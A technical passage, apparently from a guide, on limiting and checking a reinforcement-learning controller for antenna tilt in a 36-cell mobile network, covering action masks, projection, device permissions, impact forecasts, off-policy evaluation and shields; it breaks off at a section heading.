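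The operator might forbid steeper antenna tilts around a cell that is out of service, because the neighbouring antennas have to cover its area. It might also stop all changes during a wider disturbance, as Smith and Pai do for routers. When two or more critical alarms suggest that the routers are recalculating their paths, the agent may only monitor the network, since a change could interfere with the network's own recovery.

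Ong and colleagues show how a cruder, rule-based program can set an allowed range that changes with conditions. In one example, the learned program estimates a value of 12 decibels, while the program based on expert rules gives 15, plus or minus 4. The safeguard accepts 12 because it lies between 11 and 19, but would reject 4. Similarly, a rule-based tilt program could calculate 5 degrees for a cell and let the RL controller choose anything from 4 to 6. This works only if the rule-based program sets the width of its range reliably. If its estimate is far off, the safeguard will reject good tilts and accept bad ones.

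Other limits have to cover several settings at once. Each of the 36 cells has three possible moves, which gives 3³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, joint actions. Suppose the operator lets the controller change at most four cells an hour. If k cells change, there are C(36, k) ways to choose them and two directions for each, so the number of joint actions is

C(36,0) + 2·C(36,1) + 2²·C(36,2) + 2³·C(36,3) + 2⁴·C(36,4)
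= 1 + 72 + 2,520 + 57,120 + 942,480
= 1,002,193.

The cap reduces the number of joint actions by a factor of about 150 billion. The remaining million are still too many for people to inspect, but a simulator could check them all if each check were quick. The cap also makes results easier to interpret, because if dropped calls rise in part of the area, the operator has at most four changes from that hour to consider.

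The cap and the net limit are both needed. With only the cap, the controller could choose the same cell every hour and tilt its antenna from 0 to 10 degrees. With only the net limit, it could tilt all 36 antennas down in the same hour and leave gaps between cells. Even with both, the controller can make 96 changes a day, and 72 are enough to move every antenna by two degrees. An operator that considers this too much can also limit the total movement across the area.

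### Waiting, measuring and expiry

The minimum wait between changes should depend on how long it takes to see a change's effect. If a normal cell drops ten calls an hour and the limit is twelve, one hour's count is too noisy to show which cells are at the limit. Over ten hours, the normal count is 100, the limit is 120 and chance typically moves the count by about ten. Ten hours is therefore roughly the shortest period that can distinguish a cell at the limit from a normal one, though not with certainty.

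A controller that changes a cell every hour can make nine more changes before that evidence is available. Making it wait ten hours would slow its learning considerably. The operator could instead keep the one-hour wait and rely on the net limit to restrict how far the antenna moves in the meantime. The 36-cell example keeps the one-hour wait because an hour is long enough to reveal serious harm, such as a cell dropping 40 calls instead of ten.

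Rate limits restrict the number of actions over a longer period. Smith and Pai suggest a default of five actions an hour in total and three per target in 24 hours, with upper limits of 20 and five. For actions that the software cannot undo, the default is one per target in 24 hours and the upper limit is two. Smith and Pai intended these figures for repairing faults on a single device, so the figures are only a rough guide for tuning 36 cells. Under the defaults, each antenna could still move three degrees a day, because the limits apply to the number of actions and not to how far the antenna moves.

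The software should count past actions from a permanent log. If it keeps the count only in memory, a restart resets it to zero, and a program that crashes every hour will never reach its daily limit. Smith and Pai require a log for this reason and recommend that software treat the limit as reached when it cannot read the log.

Ma and colleagues propose confining agents to authorised maintenance windows, which operators often place at night, when a fault affects fewer people. A tilt controller restricted to these hours would learn mostly from night traffic, but its last setting would still be in place during the morning rush. It may be better to allow changes on quiet days while engineers are at work, with no changes shortly before or during busy periods. Ma and colleagues also require an agent to check that its data are recent. For the 36 cells, the software could block any change to a cell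 whose latest measurements are more than an hour old.

A change can also have an expiry time, after which the setting returns to its approved value unless someone confirms the change or its measurements pass a test. With an expiry time of 24 hours, an antenna moved from 4 degrees to 5 would return to 4 the next day by default. The cell would normally drop 240 calls in that time, 48 below the limit of 288, and chance would typically change the count by about 15. Expiry protects the network even when monitoring fails, because the setting returns to its approved value without anyone having to notice a problem.

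The timer must run outside the controller, or a crash would stop both. A return to an approved setting should take priority over the controller's new changes. Otherwise the controller could use up its four changes for the hour and leave a harmful tilt in place. Several returns in one hour can disturb neighbouring cells that the controller has since adjusted to match the changed tilts, so the operator should spread them out when none is urgent.

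### Masking disallowed actions

For a controller that chooses from a short list, the usual way to apply limits is masking, which removes disallowed actions before the policy chooses. A policy network typically gives each action a a score l(a), called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(l(a)) / Σ_b exp(l(b)).

The sum runs over all actions b. A mask m(a,s) is 1 if the limits allow action a in state s and 0 if they do not. The masked probabilities are

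π′(a|s) = m(a,s)·π(a|s) / Σ_b m(b,s)·π(b|s).

Suppose an antenna is tilted at 10 degrees and the policy chooses −1 with probability 0.2, no change with probability 0.3 and +1 with probability 0.5. The mask removes +1, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.4 for −1 and 0.6 for no change. The mask must always leave at least one action available, or this calculation divides by zero. For tilt, that action can be "no change".

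A controller that estimates each action's value instead of a probability picks the allowed action with the highest value. Because the tilt policy handles one cell at a time, the software enforces the limit of four cells an hour by masking both −1 and +1 for the remaining cells once four have changed. Cells early in the sequence would then use up the allowance every hour, so the software should vary the order or start with the cells where the policy predicts the largest gain.

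*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) examines how masking disallowed actions affects learning. Software masks an action by replacing its logit with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000. In the paper's example, the program has four equally likely actions, takes the first and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update changes the four logits in the proportions 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the third action is masked, the proportions become 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the disallowed action has no influence on the update. Huang and Ontañón proved that this is a correct update for the masked policy.

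They also compared masking with penalties for disallowed actions in a simple strategy game, where the program had to gather resources on maps from 4×4 to 24×24 squares. On the largest map, a random choice of which unit to command was valid only about 0.3% of the time. With masking, the program reached an average score of 40 on every map. With penalties instead, it mostly learned to avoid invalid choices but rarely found anything that earned a reward, and its average score never exceeded 1 on the three larger maps.

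Penalizing an invalid action can also discourage the policy from choosing it in states where it is valid. *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing Modulation* (2026), a study of controllers that assign routes and spectrum in optical networks, cites a proof that training without a mask can suppress valid actions in states the policy has not visited, because all states share the same neural-network weights. The tilt policy has the same risk because all 36 cells share it. If it learns not to choose +1 at 10 degrees, it may also become less likely to choose +1 at 4 degrees, where the step could help.

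One weakness of masking is that the program doesn't learn the limit. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score on the largest map fell to about 17. In games of at most 200 steps, the program chose an invalid unit about 150 times. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), on factory scheduling, explains part of the reason. Training lowers the probability of a valid action that turns out badly, but it doesn't do this for masked actions. So the tilt policy could come to prefer moving from 10 to 11 degrees over the allowed steps, because it was never trained on the result. A mask used in training therefore has to stay in place on the live network.

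The learning algorithm also has to account for the mask. In one of Huang and Ontañón's tests, the program used the mask to choose its actions but not to calculate its updates. It still learned, but its policy changed much more abruptly between updates, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% when the updates also used the mask. The optical-network study is more favourable to letting masked actions influence the updates, because this can help the neural network learn useful features. Whether the updates should use the mask therefore depends on the training method, but an operator should not add a mask to a supplier's controller without telling the supplier.

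Masks can also exclude actions that are possible but that an engineer judges unwise, as *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) proposes for business planning problems. Because the controller never tries these actions, the data it collects cannot reveal whether the engineer was wrong. The operator should record the reason for each such mask and periodically test the mask in a simulator.

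### Clipping and projecting values

Some controllers output a number, such as a tilt of 6.3 degrees, instead of choosing from a list. The simplest way to keep that number within an allowed range is clipping, which replaces a value outside the range with the nearest limit. If the range is 0 to 10 degrees, clipping changes a proposed tilt u to min(max(u, 0), 10), so 11 becomes 10.

Clipping each value separately cannot enforce a limit that covers several settings. Suppose two neighbouring antennas may have a combined tilt of at most 12 degrees, and the controller proposes 8 and 7. Both values lie within the range, but their sum is 15. Projection deals with this by finding the closest combination that satisfies all the limits. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it as

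minimise ½‖ũ − u‖² subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0,

where u is the proposed action, ũ is the replacement, x is the state and s expresses the safety limits. In the example, projection takes 1.5 degrees off each antenna and gives 6.5 and 5.5.

The closest safe action is unique if the safe set is convex, meaning every point on a straight line between two safe actions is also safe. Whole-degree tilts do not meet this condition. If the proposal is 8 and 7, then 6 and 6 is as close as 7 and 5, so the software needs a rule for choosing between them. Rounding up the closest fractional tilts, 6.5 and 5.5, would give 7 and 6, which breaks the limit. If the equipment accepts only whole degrees, the projection itself has to account for this.

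Clipping and projection both remove information that the controller could learn from. If the limit is 10 degrees and the controller proposes 11, 15 or 30, the antenna goes to 10 each time and the reward is the same, so the controller can't learn that 11 was closer to an acceptable value. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Its effect depends on where the projection happens. If the software projects the action after it leaves the policy, the controller can learn the effect of the projection only from its rewards. If the projection is the last layer of the policy, training differentiates through it, and the part of the gradient that would move an unsafe proposal closer to the safe range can vanish.

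Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor drone, a navigation task and an energy management problem. With an algorithm that always picks the same action in a given state, projection inside the policy often did worse, and several training runs failed to settle on a good policy. Corrections to the training method removed most of the difference and sometimes made projection inside the policy the better arrangement, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. With an algorithm that chooses actions by probability, the two arrangements gave the same results.

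When the projection is outside the policy, a common remedy is to add a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. The penalty is then smaller for a proposal of 11 degrees than for one of 15, and the controller learns to propose values closer to the allowed range. In the pendulum task, a large penalty made performance much worse. In the navigation task, where the best route ran close to the obstacles, penalties slightly reduced the performance of the algorithm that chooses actions by probability. None of the four tasks involved a communications network, so an operator should expect to repeat the comparison on its own simulator.

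Penalties are useful here, which is consistent with Huang and Ontañón's results. In their game, an invalid action achieved nothing, and penalties taught the program what to avoid without helping it find rewards. With projection, the software always carries out a safe action, and the penalty only adds information about the proposed action.

Clipping is unsuitable for proposals far outside the allowed range. If a controller proposes a tilt of 40 degrees, something has probably failed, and clipping would set the antenna to the steepest tilt it can reach. Smith and Pai reject any value outside its range instead of correcting it. For tilt, the software could correct proposals up to one degree outside the range, and otherwise leave the antenna where it is and raise an alarm. In either case, it should log both the proposed and the executed value, because anyone who later trains a controller on the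 proposals alone would wrongly conclude that the network had run at 40 degrees.

### Permissions on the device

Masking runs inside the controller's own software, where a fault can disable it, so a guardrail also needs a check that the controller cannot bypass. A shield can reapply the limits to every request, using the current settings and the log, and some shields also evaluate an action's likely consequences. The equipment can provide another layer of protection.

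Many network devices accept configuration changes through a protocol called NETCONF or its web-based relative, RESTCONF. Neither protocol itself has a standard way to restrict what each user may do. *Network Configuration Access Control Model* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018), published as Internet Standard RFC 8341, defines one. An administrator places users in groups and writes rules that permit or deny operations on specific parts of the configuration. By default, the device refuses any write that no rule permits, so the rules work as an allow-list for writes. The accompanying data model also provides a marker for sensitive security settings. Only a special recovery session can change a marked setting, unless a rule explicitly allows someone else to.

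The operator would give the controller its own account that can change only the tilt setting of the 36 cells. If a software fault then produced a command to restart the base station or change its management address, the base station would refuse it. This protection is lost if the controller shares an engineer's account or if its own account can edit the access rules. Ma and colleagues want any framework for supervising agents to support permissions at this level of detail.

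Access rules have a narrow scope. They can determine whether an account may write the tilt setting, but not whether a change from 4 degrees to 9 is too large or comes too soon after the last one. The device may reject 11 degrees because its own data model gives the setting a range of 0 to 10. Step, net and rate limits need software that knows the history, as the limits for the example show:

| Limit for the 36 cells | Value | Where to enforce it |
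|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Tilt by −1, 0 or +1 degree | Mask and shield; device permissions for the setting itself |
| Parameter range | 0 to 10 degrees | Mask, shield and device |
| Net change | At most 2 degrees from the last approved tilt | Mask and shield |
| Cells changed per hour | At most four | Mask and shield |
| Minimum wait | One hour for each cell | Shield, using the log |
| Expiry | 24 hours unless confirmed | Timer outside the controller |

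### Failures that a list cannot foresee

Ma and colleagues object that static guardrails such as allowlists and blocklists assume that designers can define every way an agent may fail. Agents built on language models can produce actions and reasoning that nobody anticipated. Wu and colleagues go further and argue that predefined rules cannot reliably constrain such agents.

The objection is strong against a list of prohibitions, which blocks a dangerous action only if someone thought of it in advance. With an allow-list, if the tilt controller's software produces a command that nobody imagined, the shield still blocks it because it is not one of the three permitted moves. An allow-list gives less protection when a language-model agent is allowed to run general commands, because a single entry can cover an enormous number of actions. Smith and Pai avoid this problem by forbidding arbitrary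 commands and discarding any proposal that does not match the registry.

An allow-list cannot rule out harm from the actions it permits. Four permitted antenna tilts in neighbouring cells may together open a gap in coverage, and a step that was safe may become harmful after a new building goes up. Wu and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which several agents each follow their own plans correctly but together put the network into a catastrophic state. Limits on joint actions and net change reduce such risks, but the operator must also choose those limits in advance and may choose badly.

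Both drafts keep fixed limits in practice. Wu and colleagues define control as setting a deterministic boundary before the agent acts, and Ma and colleagues include permissions, time windows and human approval among their requirements. Both drafts also add ways to observe an agent while it runs, interrupt it and undo what it has done. For the tilt controller, fixed limits determine which changes are possible and how quickly they can accumulate. They cannot determine in advance whether a permitted change is likely to push dropped calls above 0.60%, because that depends on traffic and on the neighbouring cells.

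## Estimating the effect of a change before it is made

An impact limit is the largest worsening of a named KPI that an operator will accept from a change. It needs a number that software can compare with a forecast, so "no serious harm" is too vague. It must also specify the cells, the hours and the point of comparison. Without these, two engineers could apply "dropped calls no higher than 0.60%" to the same change and disagree about whether it passes.

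### The parts of an impact limit

The operator has to choose the KPIs, and one is rarely enough. If a steeper tilt leaves phones at the edge of a cell without a signal, they cannot start calls that might later have dropped. The dropped-call rate then improves while the service gets worse. The operator of the 36 cells also needs a limit on failed call attempts, and probably one on download speed. The supplier's PotentialImpactInfo record may indicate other KPIs to limit.

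The area has to include neighbouring cells, and the limit has to hold in each cell separately, because the area's average can stay within the limit while one cell gets much worse. The period should match how long the setting may stay in place without confirmation, which is 24 hours in the example. A daily average can stay within the limit despite one bad hour. If a cell drops 0.48% of its calls for 23 hours and 2% for one, the average is 0.54%. The operator could apply the 0.60% limit to the daily average and set a separate, higher limit for any single hour.

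The threshold can be absolute, such as 0.60% in every cell, or relative, such as 20% above the cell's own baseline. The two agree for a cell that normally drops 0.50% of calls. In a cell that normally drops 0.10%, the relative limit is 0.12%, so less than one extra dropped call an hour would be enough to block a change. The absolute limit would let the same cell's drop rate rise to almost six times its normal level. In a cell that already drops 0.70%, the absolute limit blocks every change, including one that would lower the rate to 0.65%. A workable rule combines an absolute ceiling with a looser relative limit, and in cells above the ceiling allows only changes that lower the drop rate.

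### Choosing a baseline

The operator compares the prediction with a baseline. Dropped calls vary with traffic, so the baseline in the example, 0.50%, is an average over the day. The table shows two proposed tilt changes in one cell, with a limit of 0.10 percentage points above the baseline. Each prediction is for the hour after the change.

| Time of change | Predicted rate | Against the hour before | Against the daily average | Against the same hour on recent weekdays |
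|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 0.57% | 0.46%: fails (+0.11) | 0.50%: passes (+0.07) | 0.58%: passes (−0.01) |
| 21:00 | 0.50% | 0.52%: passes (−0.02) | 0.50%: passes (0.00) | 0.38%: fails (+0.12) |

The 17:00 change fails the comparison with the previous hour only because the evening peak is starting. The 21:00 change passes that comparison because traffic is easing, although the cell would perform much worse than on a normal evening. An absolute limit of 0.60% would allow both changes.

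The ideal baseline is the rate the cell would have had in the same hour without the change. The same hour on recent weekdays approximates it, but not during a storm or a football match. A prediction model can instead forecast the rate for that hour with and without the change, and the operator can apply the limit to the difference. Nobody can fully check such a pair of forecasts. *What If We Had Used a Different App?* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2024) points out that once a network has run one option, it is impossible to observe what the other would have done in the same conditions.

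Regularly recalculating the baseline can also hide slow damage. If the operator recalculates it every month, a controller that raises the drop rate by 0.05 points a month passes every time, and after six months the cell drops 0.80% of its calls. The operator can prevent this by keeping a baseline from before the controller started, or by keeping the absolute ceiling as well.

### Digital twins and simulators

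A digital twin uses a description of the network to predict the effect of a change. For a change in antenna tilt, it uses the positions of the antennas and buildings to trace the paths of radio waves between antennas and phones, and so calculates the signal strength at each place. Further models then estimate which cell each phone uses, how busy the cells become and how many calls drop. The prediction is reliable only if the map, building materials, traffic and equipment behaviour in the twin are all close to reality.

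*How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (2025) describes a gap between the digital twin and the real network as inevitable, because the map may omit or misplace objects and the materials may be unknown. Zhang, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *oneTwin*, measured this gap on a public cellular network by driving around a university campus. Even after careful calibration, the simulated signal strength was wrong by 7.81 decibels on average, a factor of six in received power, and by up to 46.96 decibels. They then added a neural network that learns continually from new measurements. Its error was 36% lower than that of the best existing methods on test data similar to its training data, and 57% lower on unfamiliar data.

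The benefit of calibration varies widely. In *Automatic Network Planning with Digital Radio Twin* (2025), adjusting the building materials to fit a drive test reduced the mean squared error by only 9%, or the root-mean-square error by about 5%. *AIRMap* (2025) reports a median error of about 5% after using field measurements to rescale a neural network's radio map. The median describes a typical location, but calls tend to drop in the worst ones. All three studies tested radio signals, not dropped calls, so their figures leave out errors that later steps of the prediction can add.

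Some of the error cancels when the operator uses the twin only to predict a difference. If the map lacks a building, the simulations for tilts of 4 and 5 degrees are both wrong in much the same way. The operator can therefore add the predicted change, such as 0.06 percentage points, to the cell's measured rate of 0.50%. Some error remains because the steeper beam may hit the missing building when the old one passed over it.

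A digital twin's speed limits how many changes it can check. The twin in *Automatic Network Planning with Digital Radio Twin* takes an average of 1.24 seconds to simulate five base stations. At that speed, it would take about two weeks to check the roughly one million combinations available to the 36-cell controller in a single hour. The twin can instead check the few combinations that the controller ranks highest. Neural networks trained to imitate a simulator are faster, but according to *Toward Composable Network Digital Twins* (2026), they lose accuracy and need retraining when the network's layout or traffic changes substantially.

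### What the IRTF and IETF drafts claim

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) present impact analysis as one of the main uses of a network's digital twin in *Network Digital Twin (NDT)*, a draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research counterpart of the IETF. They describe an inner loop in which software proposes changes and the twin evaluates their effect on services until they find a satisfactory solution. An outer loop then applies that solution to the network. The draft reflects the consensus of its research group, and IRTF records show no opposition to publishing it, but it is not a candidate for an internet standard.

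Zhou and colleagues claim that engineers can refine changes "under real conditions but in a risk-free environment". The trial is risk-free because no customer uses the twin, but the safety of the change that follows depends on how accurate the prediction was. The draft lists data accuracy, modelling complexity and real-time synchronisation as open problems, and gives no measured prediction errors. It also concentrates on internet-protocol and data-centre networks, where some effects, such as whether a route exists, depend mostly on the configuration. Dropped calls in mobile networks also depend on buildings, weather and where people go.

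*Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, places the digital twin in an approval process for language-model agents. An agent proposes a configuration, the twin checks it and produces a report, and the operator approves the plan before another agent applies it. To be useful for enforcing an impact limit, the report would need to give the size and uncertainty of the predicted effect, because a result of "valid" alone does not distinguish a predicted dropped-call rate of 0.46% from one of 0.59%.

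### Models learned from past changes

An operator can also train a model on its own records to predict future KPIs from recent KPIs and a proposed action. The model needs no map, but the records must contain enough examples of the action and show the conditions in which past controllers or engineers chose it.

Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Network Control with a World Model*, trained models at Ericsson on six months of data from 150 sectors of a live network. The models had to predict what would happen if a controller switched off spare cells to save energy. A cell that is switched off carries no load, but one type of model predicted a load close to the recorded one, as if the cell had stayed on. Its average error on the test data was about the same as that of a better-designed model that correctly predicted zero. A low average error therefore doesn't prove that a model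 has learned what actions do. The operator should also give the model the same history with different actions and check whether the forecasts change sensibly.

Effects on neighbouring cells are even harder to predict. In *RAN-JEPA*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 30 million records of normal operation, without deliberate changes, from 264 base stations. They then trained it on 90 days of experiments in which they put cells to sleep and woke them, using real equipment with four cells and simulated phones. After a cell went to sleep, the model's error for the neighbouring cells was 0.97 to 1.00 times that of a forecast that repeated the last 15 minutes. A rule based on the previous day's data had 1.22 to 1.74 times the error of that forecast.

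RAN-JEPA was still useful for choosing actions. Repeating the last 15 minutes gives the same forecast for every action, so it cannot rank them. A controller using RAN-JEPA kept cells asleep 17.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the rule, while causing about the same congestion. An impact limit requires an estimate of how much each neighbour would be harmed, as well as a ranking of actions. RAN-JEPA's estimates of that harm were barely better than assuming no change.

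A model can also misjudge a change if engineers' reasons for making it in the past also affected the outcome. If engineers tilt antennas down before big concerts, the records will show many downward tilts followed by dropped calls, even though the crowds caused the dropped calls and the tilts may have reduced them. Statisticians call this confounding. A model can correct for it if the records include the concerts, but not if the engineers acted on something that nobody logged.

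Qchohi, Moysen Cortes and Zecchin (2026), in *Confounding-Valid Conformal Inference for Counterfactual KPIs in Wireless Networks*, used a simulation to measure how a variable missing from the log affects such estimates. A controller chose between two ways of sharing radio capacity among phones, and the log omitted how much capacity was available. An established method produced intervals that should have contained the true result 90% of the time. They did so 91% of the time when available capacity had no influence on the controller's choice, but only 78% when it determined the choice entirely. Adding 50 records in which the choice was random restored the average to about 90%. With so few random records, results still varied between runs. For one of the two options, the intervals contained the true result less than 87.5% of the time in 23% to 30% of runs.

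### Off-policy evaluation

The operator may also want to know how a whole new policy would perform, for example before it installs a retrained version of the tilt controller. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records gathered under the old policy. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records of actions that the new policy would take more often. Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere (2020), in *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization*, apply it to antenna tilt:

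R̂(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ w(sᵢ, aᵢ)·δᵢ, where w(s, a) = π(a|s) / λ(a|s).

Here λ is the old policy, π the new one and N the number of records. In record i, the network was in state sᵢ, the old policy took action aᵢ, and performance then worsened by δᵢ. If the old policy chose an action 1% of the time and the new one would choose it 25% of the time, each record of that action counts 25 times.

The estimate is correct on average, but its variance can be large. Vannella and colleagues give the variance as

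E[σ²w²]/N + Var[δ̄w]/N,

where δ̄ is the average worsening for a given state and action, and σ² is the variance of the noise around it. The first term grows with the average squared weight, which in a given state is Σₐ π(a|s)²/λ(a|s). Suppose the old tilt policy chose −1, 0 and +1 with probabilities of 1%, 98% and 1%. For a new policy with 25%, 50% and 25%, the average squared weight is

0.25²/0.01 + 0.50²/0.98 + 0.25²/0.01 = 12.8.

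If the noise is the same for every action, 10,000 records carry about as much information as 780 records from the new policy itself.

| New policy (−1 / 0 / +1) | Weight of a +1 record | Average squared weight | What 10,000 records are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 98% / 1% | 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 5% / 90% / 5% | 5 | 1.3 | 7,500 |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 25 | 12.8 | 780 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

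For a controller that plans ahead, the weights of successive actions multiply. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that the variance can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps. Even the mild change in the table's second row has an average squared weight of about 880 over 24 hourly steps, so 10,000 recorded days would give an effective sample size of about eleven days.

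The formula also fails without warning when the old policy never took an action that the new policy might take. With no records of that action to weight, the estimate leaves out any harm it would cause. Before using the result, the operator has to check that every action the new policy might take appears in the records for similar conditions.

Vannella and colleagues tested the approach on 309,435 records from real 4G networks, most of which recorded no change in tilt. They compared importance sampling with the direct method, which trains a model to predict the worsening δ for each state and action, then averages the predictions over the new policy's choices. The direct method has lower variance but is biased wherever the model is wrong. Both methods produced policies that outperformed the rule-based program that had generated the data, and the direct method produced the best. The researchers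 evaluated the policies on held-out records, without running them, so the test data also contained few real tilt changes.

Other work reduces the error or measures it. The old policy's probabilities are often unknown, so Vannella and colleagues estimated them from the data. Hanna, Niekum and Stone found that estimating them from the same records is often more accurate than using the true ones, because it corrects for chance imbalances in the actions (*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, 2018). *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) avoids the weights and calculates upper and lower bounds on the new policy's value from all the estimates that are consistent with the data. For antenna tilt, *Learning Optimal Antenna Tilt Control Policies* (2022) derives the minimum number of records that any algorithm needs to find a nearly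 optimal policy with a chosen level of confidence.

Whichever method the operator uses, the result is an average over many situations. A new tilt policy can reduce dropped calls overall and still push one cell's dropped-call rate above 0.60%. Off-policy evaluation can therefore help the operator decide whether to install a policy, but each change the policy proposes still needs its own check.

### Applying the limit to an upper bound

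Suppose a model predicts that a tilt change will give a cell a dropped-call rate of 0.56%, with a standard error of 0.03 points. The prediction is below the 0.60% limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the one-sided 95% upper bound is

0.56 + 1.645 × 0.03 = 0.609%,

so the change fails. There is a 9% chance that the true rate would exceed 0.60%. The 36-cell controller can make 96 changes a day, and if all were like this one, eight or nine would break the limit. A test on the average would also treat this change like one with the same prediction and a standard error of 0.10, which has a 34% chance of exceeding the limit.

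The bound matters more because the controller searches for actions that look good. Suppose 20 possible changes would each actually give 0.62%, with independent prediction errors of 0.03 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 predictions will typically be about 0.56%, so a test on the average would approve that change, while a test on its upper bound of 0.61% would reject it. But with 1,000 candidates, the lowest prediction is typically about 0.52%, and even its upper bound passes. The operator can guard against this by checking the chosen action again with a separate model whose errors did not influence the choice.

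Checking several cells also requires a stricter bound for each one. If a cell and its six neighbours each have an independent 95% bound, there is a 30% chance that at least one of the seven bounds is too low. Keeping that chance at 5% requires a confidence level of about 99.3% for each cell, which raises the figure in the example from 0.609% to 0.63%.

These bounds apply to the underlying rate, not the count in a particular hour, which can exceed the limit by chance. Measuring harm after a change therefore requires a different test.

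A standard error is also only as reliable as the model that produces it, so the operator can check the bounds against past changes. If more than about 5% of the results were above their 95% bounds, the bounds are too low. One remedy is conformal prediction, the approach behind the intervals that Qchohi and colleagues tested. In its simplest one-sided form, the operator finds the margin that covered 95% of past errors and adds it to each new prediction. The operator has to check the bounds separately for each action. If 98% of the records are "no change" and the bounds hold for all of those, they hold for at least 98% of records overall, even if they fail for every real tilt change.

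### Actions that nobody has tried

All these methods are least reliable for the actions an agent tries when it explores. Those actions have few or no records, so a learned model has to extrapolate and importance sampling has little or no data to weight. A digital twin can simulate them, but nobody has compared its predictions for them with the real network's behavior. The error estimates are also less reliable for these actions, since they come from the same data.

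A controller can make its predictions more reliable by taking smaller steps. Moving an antenna's tilt from 4 degrees to 5 stays closer to the recorded tilts than moving it from 4 to 8, and the result improves the prediction for 6. Smaller steps take longer, however, and can prevent the controller from finding the best setting. If 8 degrees would suit a cell but 5 and 6 are both worse than 4, a controller that must stay within the impact limit at every step may never reach 8.

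A wider margin protects against errors that the model underestimates, but it also blocks good changes. Bouton and colleagues estimated this trade-off by replaying a week of live records with one of their models. When they raised the required download speed from 50 to 60 megabits per second, the controller's proposed sleep time fell from 18.4 to 13.4 hours per cell per day. The estimated share of cases with a heavily loaded remaining cell fell from 1.9% to 1.1%. The existing rule-based program achieved 4.5 hours and 0.4%.

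For the 36 cells, the gap between the normal rate and the limit is only 0.10 points. Once the standard error exceeds about 0.06 points, a change can pass the 95% test only if it is predicted to improve the rate. The operator then has to find a more accurate model, accept a higher limit or let the controller do very little.

The software can also refuse a change when the model's prediction is too uncertain. A common way to measure this uncertainty is to train several models independently and compare their predictions. In simulation, Bouton and colleagues found that controllers using such estimates were more cautious and broke the speed limit less often. In the replay of live data with the 50-megabit requirement, a version that also modelled random variation proposed 16.0 hours of sleep instead of 18.4, yet its estimated share of heavily loaded cases was slightly higher, at 2.2%. That difference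 is small compared with the spread between cases, but the reduction in sleep time gave no visible protection. Comparing models can also miss errors that they share because they were trained on the same records.

Refusing uncertain changes can rule out the operator's best options. If the model predicts a dropped-call rate of 0.42% for an untried tilt, with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, the upper bound is 0.62% and the software refuses the change. Refusing is expected to result in 1.6 more dropped calls an hour than making the change. The refusal also tends to become permanent, because the controller never collects the data that would reduce the uncertainty. Four times as many relevant records would roughly halve the standard error, and the same prediction would then pass with an upper bound of 0.52%.

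The operator can get those records through a few deliberate trials, such as one-degree steps in randomly chosen cells at quiet times. Choosing the cells at random also removes the confounding in ordinary records. These trials need their own, looser limit because the normal one would block them, and the operator must decide in advance how many extra dropped calls to accept for the information.

Leaving the tilt unchanged can also be unsafe. If a neighbouring site fails, a cell that stays at 4 degrees may exceed the 0.60% limit because its antenna does not reach the phones that have lost their signal. The software should also predict the result of "no change" and alert an engineer if that would exceed the limit too.

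## Blocking or replacing unsafe actions at run time

A forecast protects customers only if software acts on it every time the controller makes a decision. A shield is software that does this by blocking or replacing actions that fail its check.

### How a shield decides

A shield needs a safety rule, a model that predicts violations, a check to run on each action, and a substitute for actions that fail. Suppose the controller proposes tilting an antenna from 5 degrees to 6. The rule is that no cell may drop more than 0.60% of its calls, and the model predicts that a neighbouring cell could drop up to 0.63%. The action fails the check, so the shield leaves the antenna at 5 degrees and logs the proposal.

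The shield sometimes has to look more than one hour ahead. Suppose a tilt of 6 degrees is safe at night but breaks the limit in the morning rush, which starts at 07:00, and only four cells may change each hour. If twelve antennas are still at 6 degrees before the 06:00 decision, eight of them will stay there into the rush, even though every earlier step was safe when the controller took it. The shield must therefore allow at most twelve antennas at 6 degrees before the 04:00 decision, eight before 05:00 and four before 06:00.

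*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute such restrictions automatically. An engineer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "an antenna that reverses direction must then stay still for three hours". Software converts the rule into an automaton, a set of states that records whether the rule still holds, and combines it with a simplified model of the environment. It treats the result as a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks the next action, and finds all the states from which the controller can avoid breaking the rule whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of those states.

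The paper's main example is a 100-litre water tank. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second while a valve is open, and the outflow may be zero. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks any attempt to open it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and leave no safe margin. The combined model had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

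A tilt shield for all 36 cells would be far larger. The net limit in the example leaves each antenna five possible tilts, from 2 to 6 degrees, which gives 5³⁶ or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ combinations. A group of one cell and six neighbours has only 78,125, not counting traffic levels. The operator would have to build shields for small overlapping groups of cells and enforce the limit of four changes an hour separately.

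### Acting before or after the controller chooses

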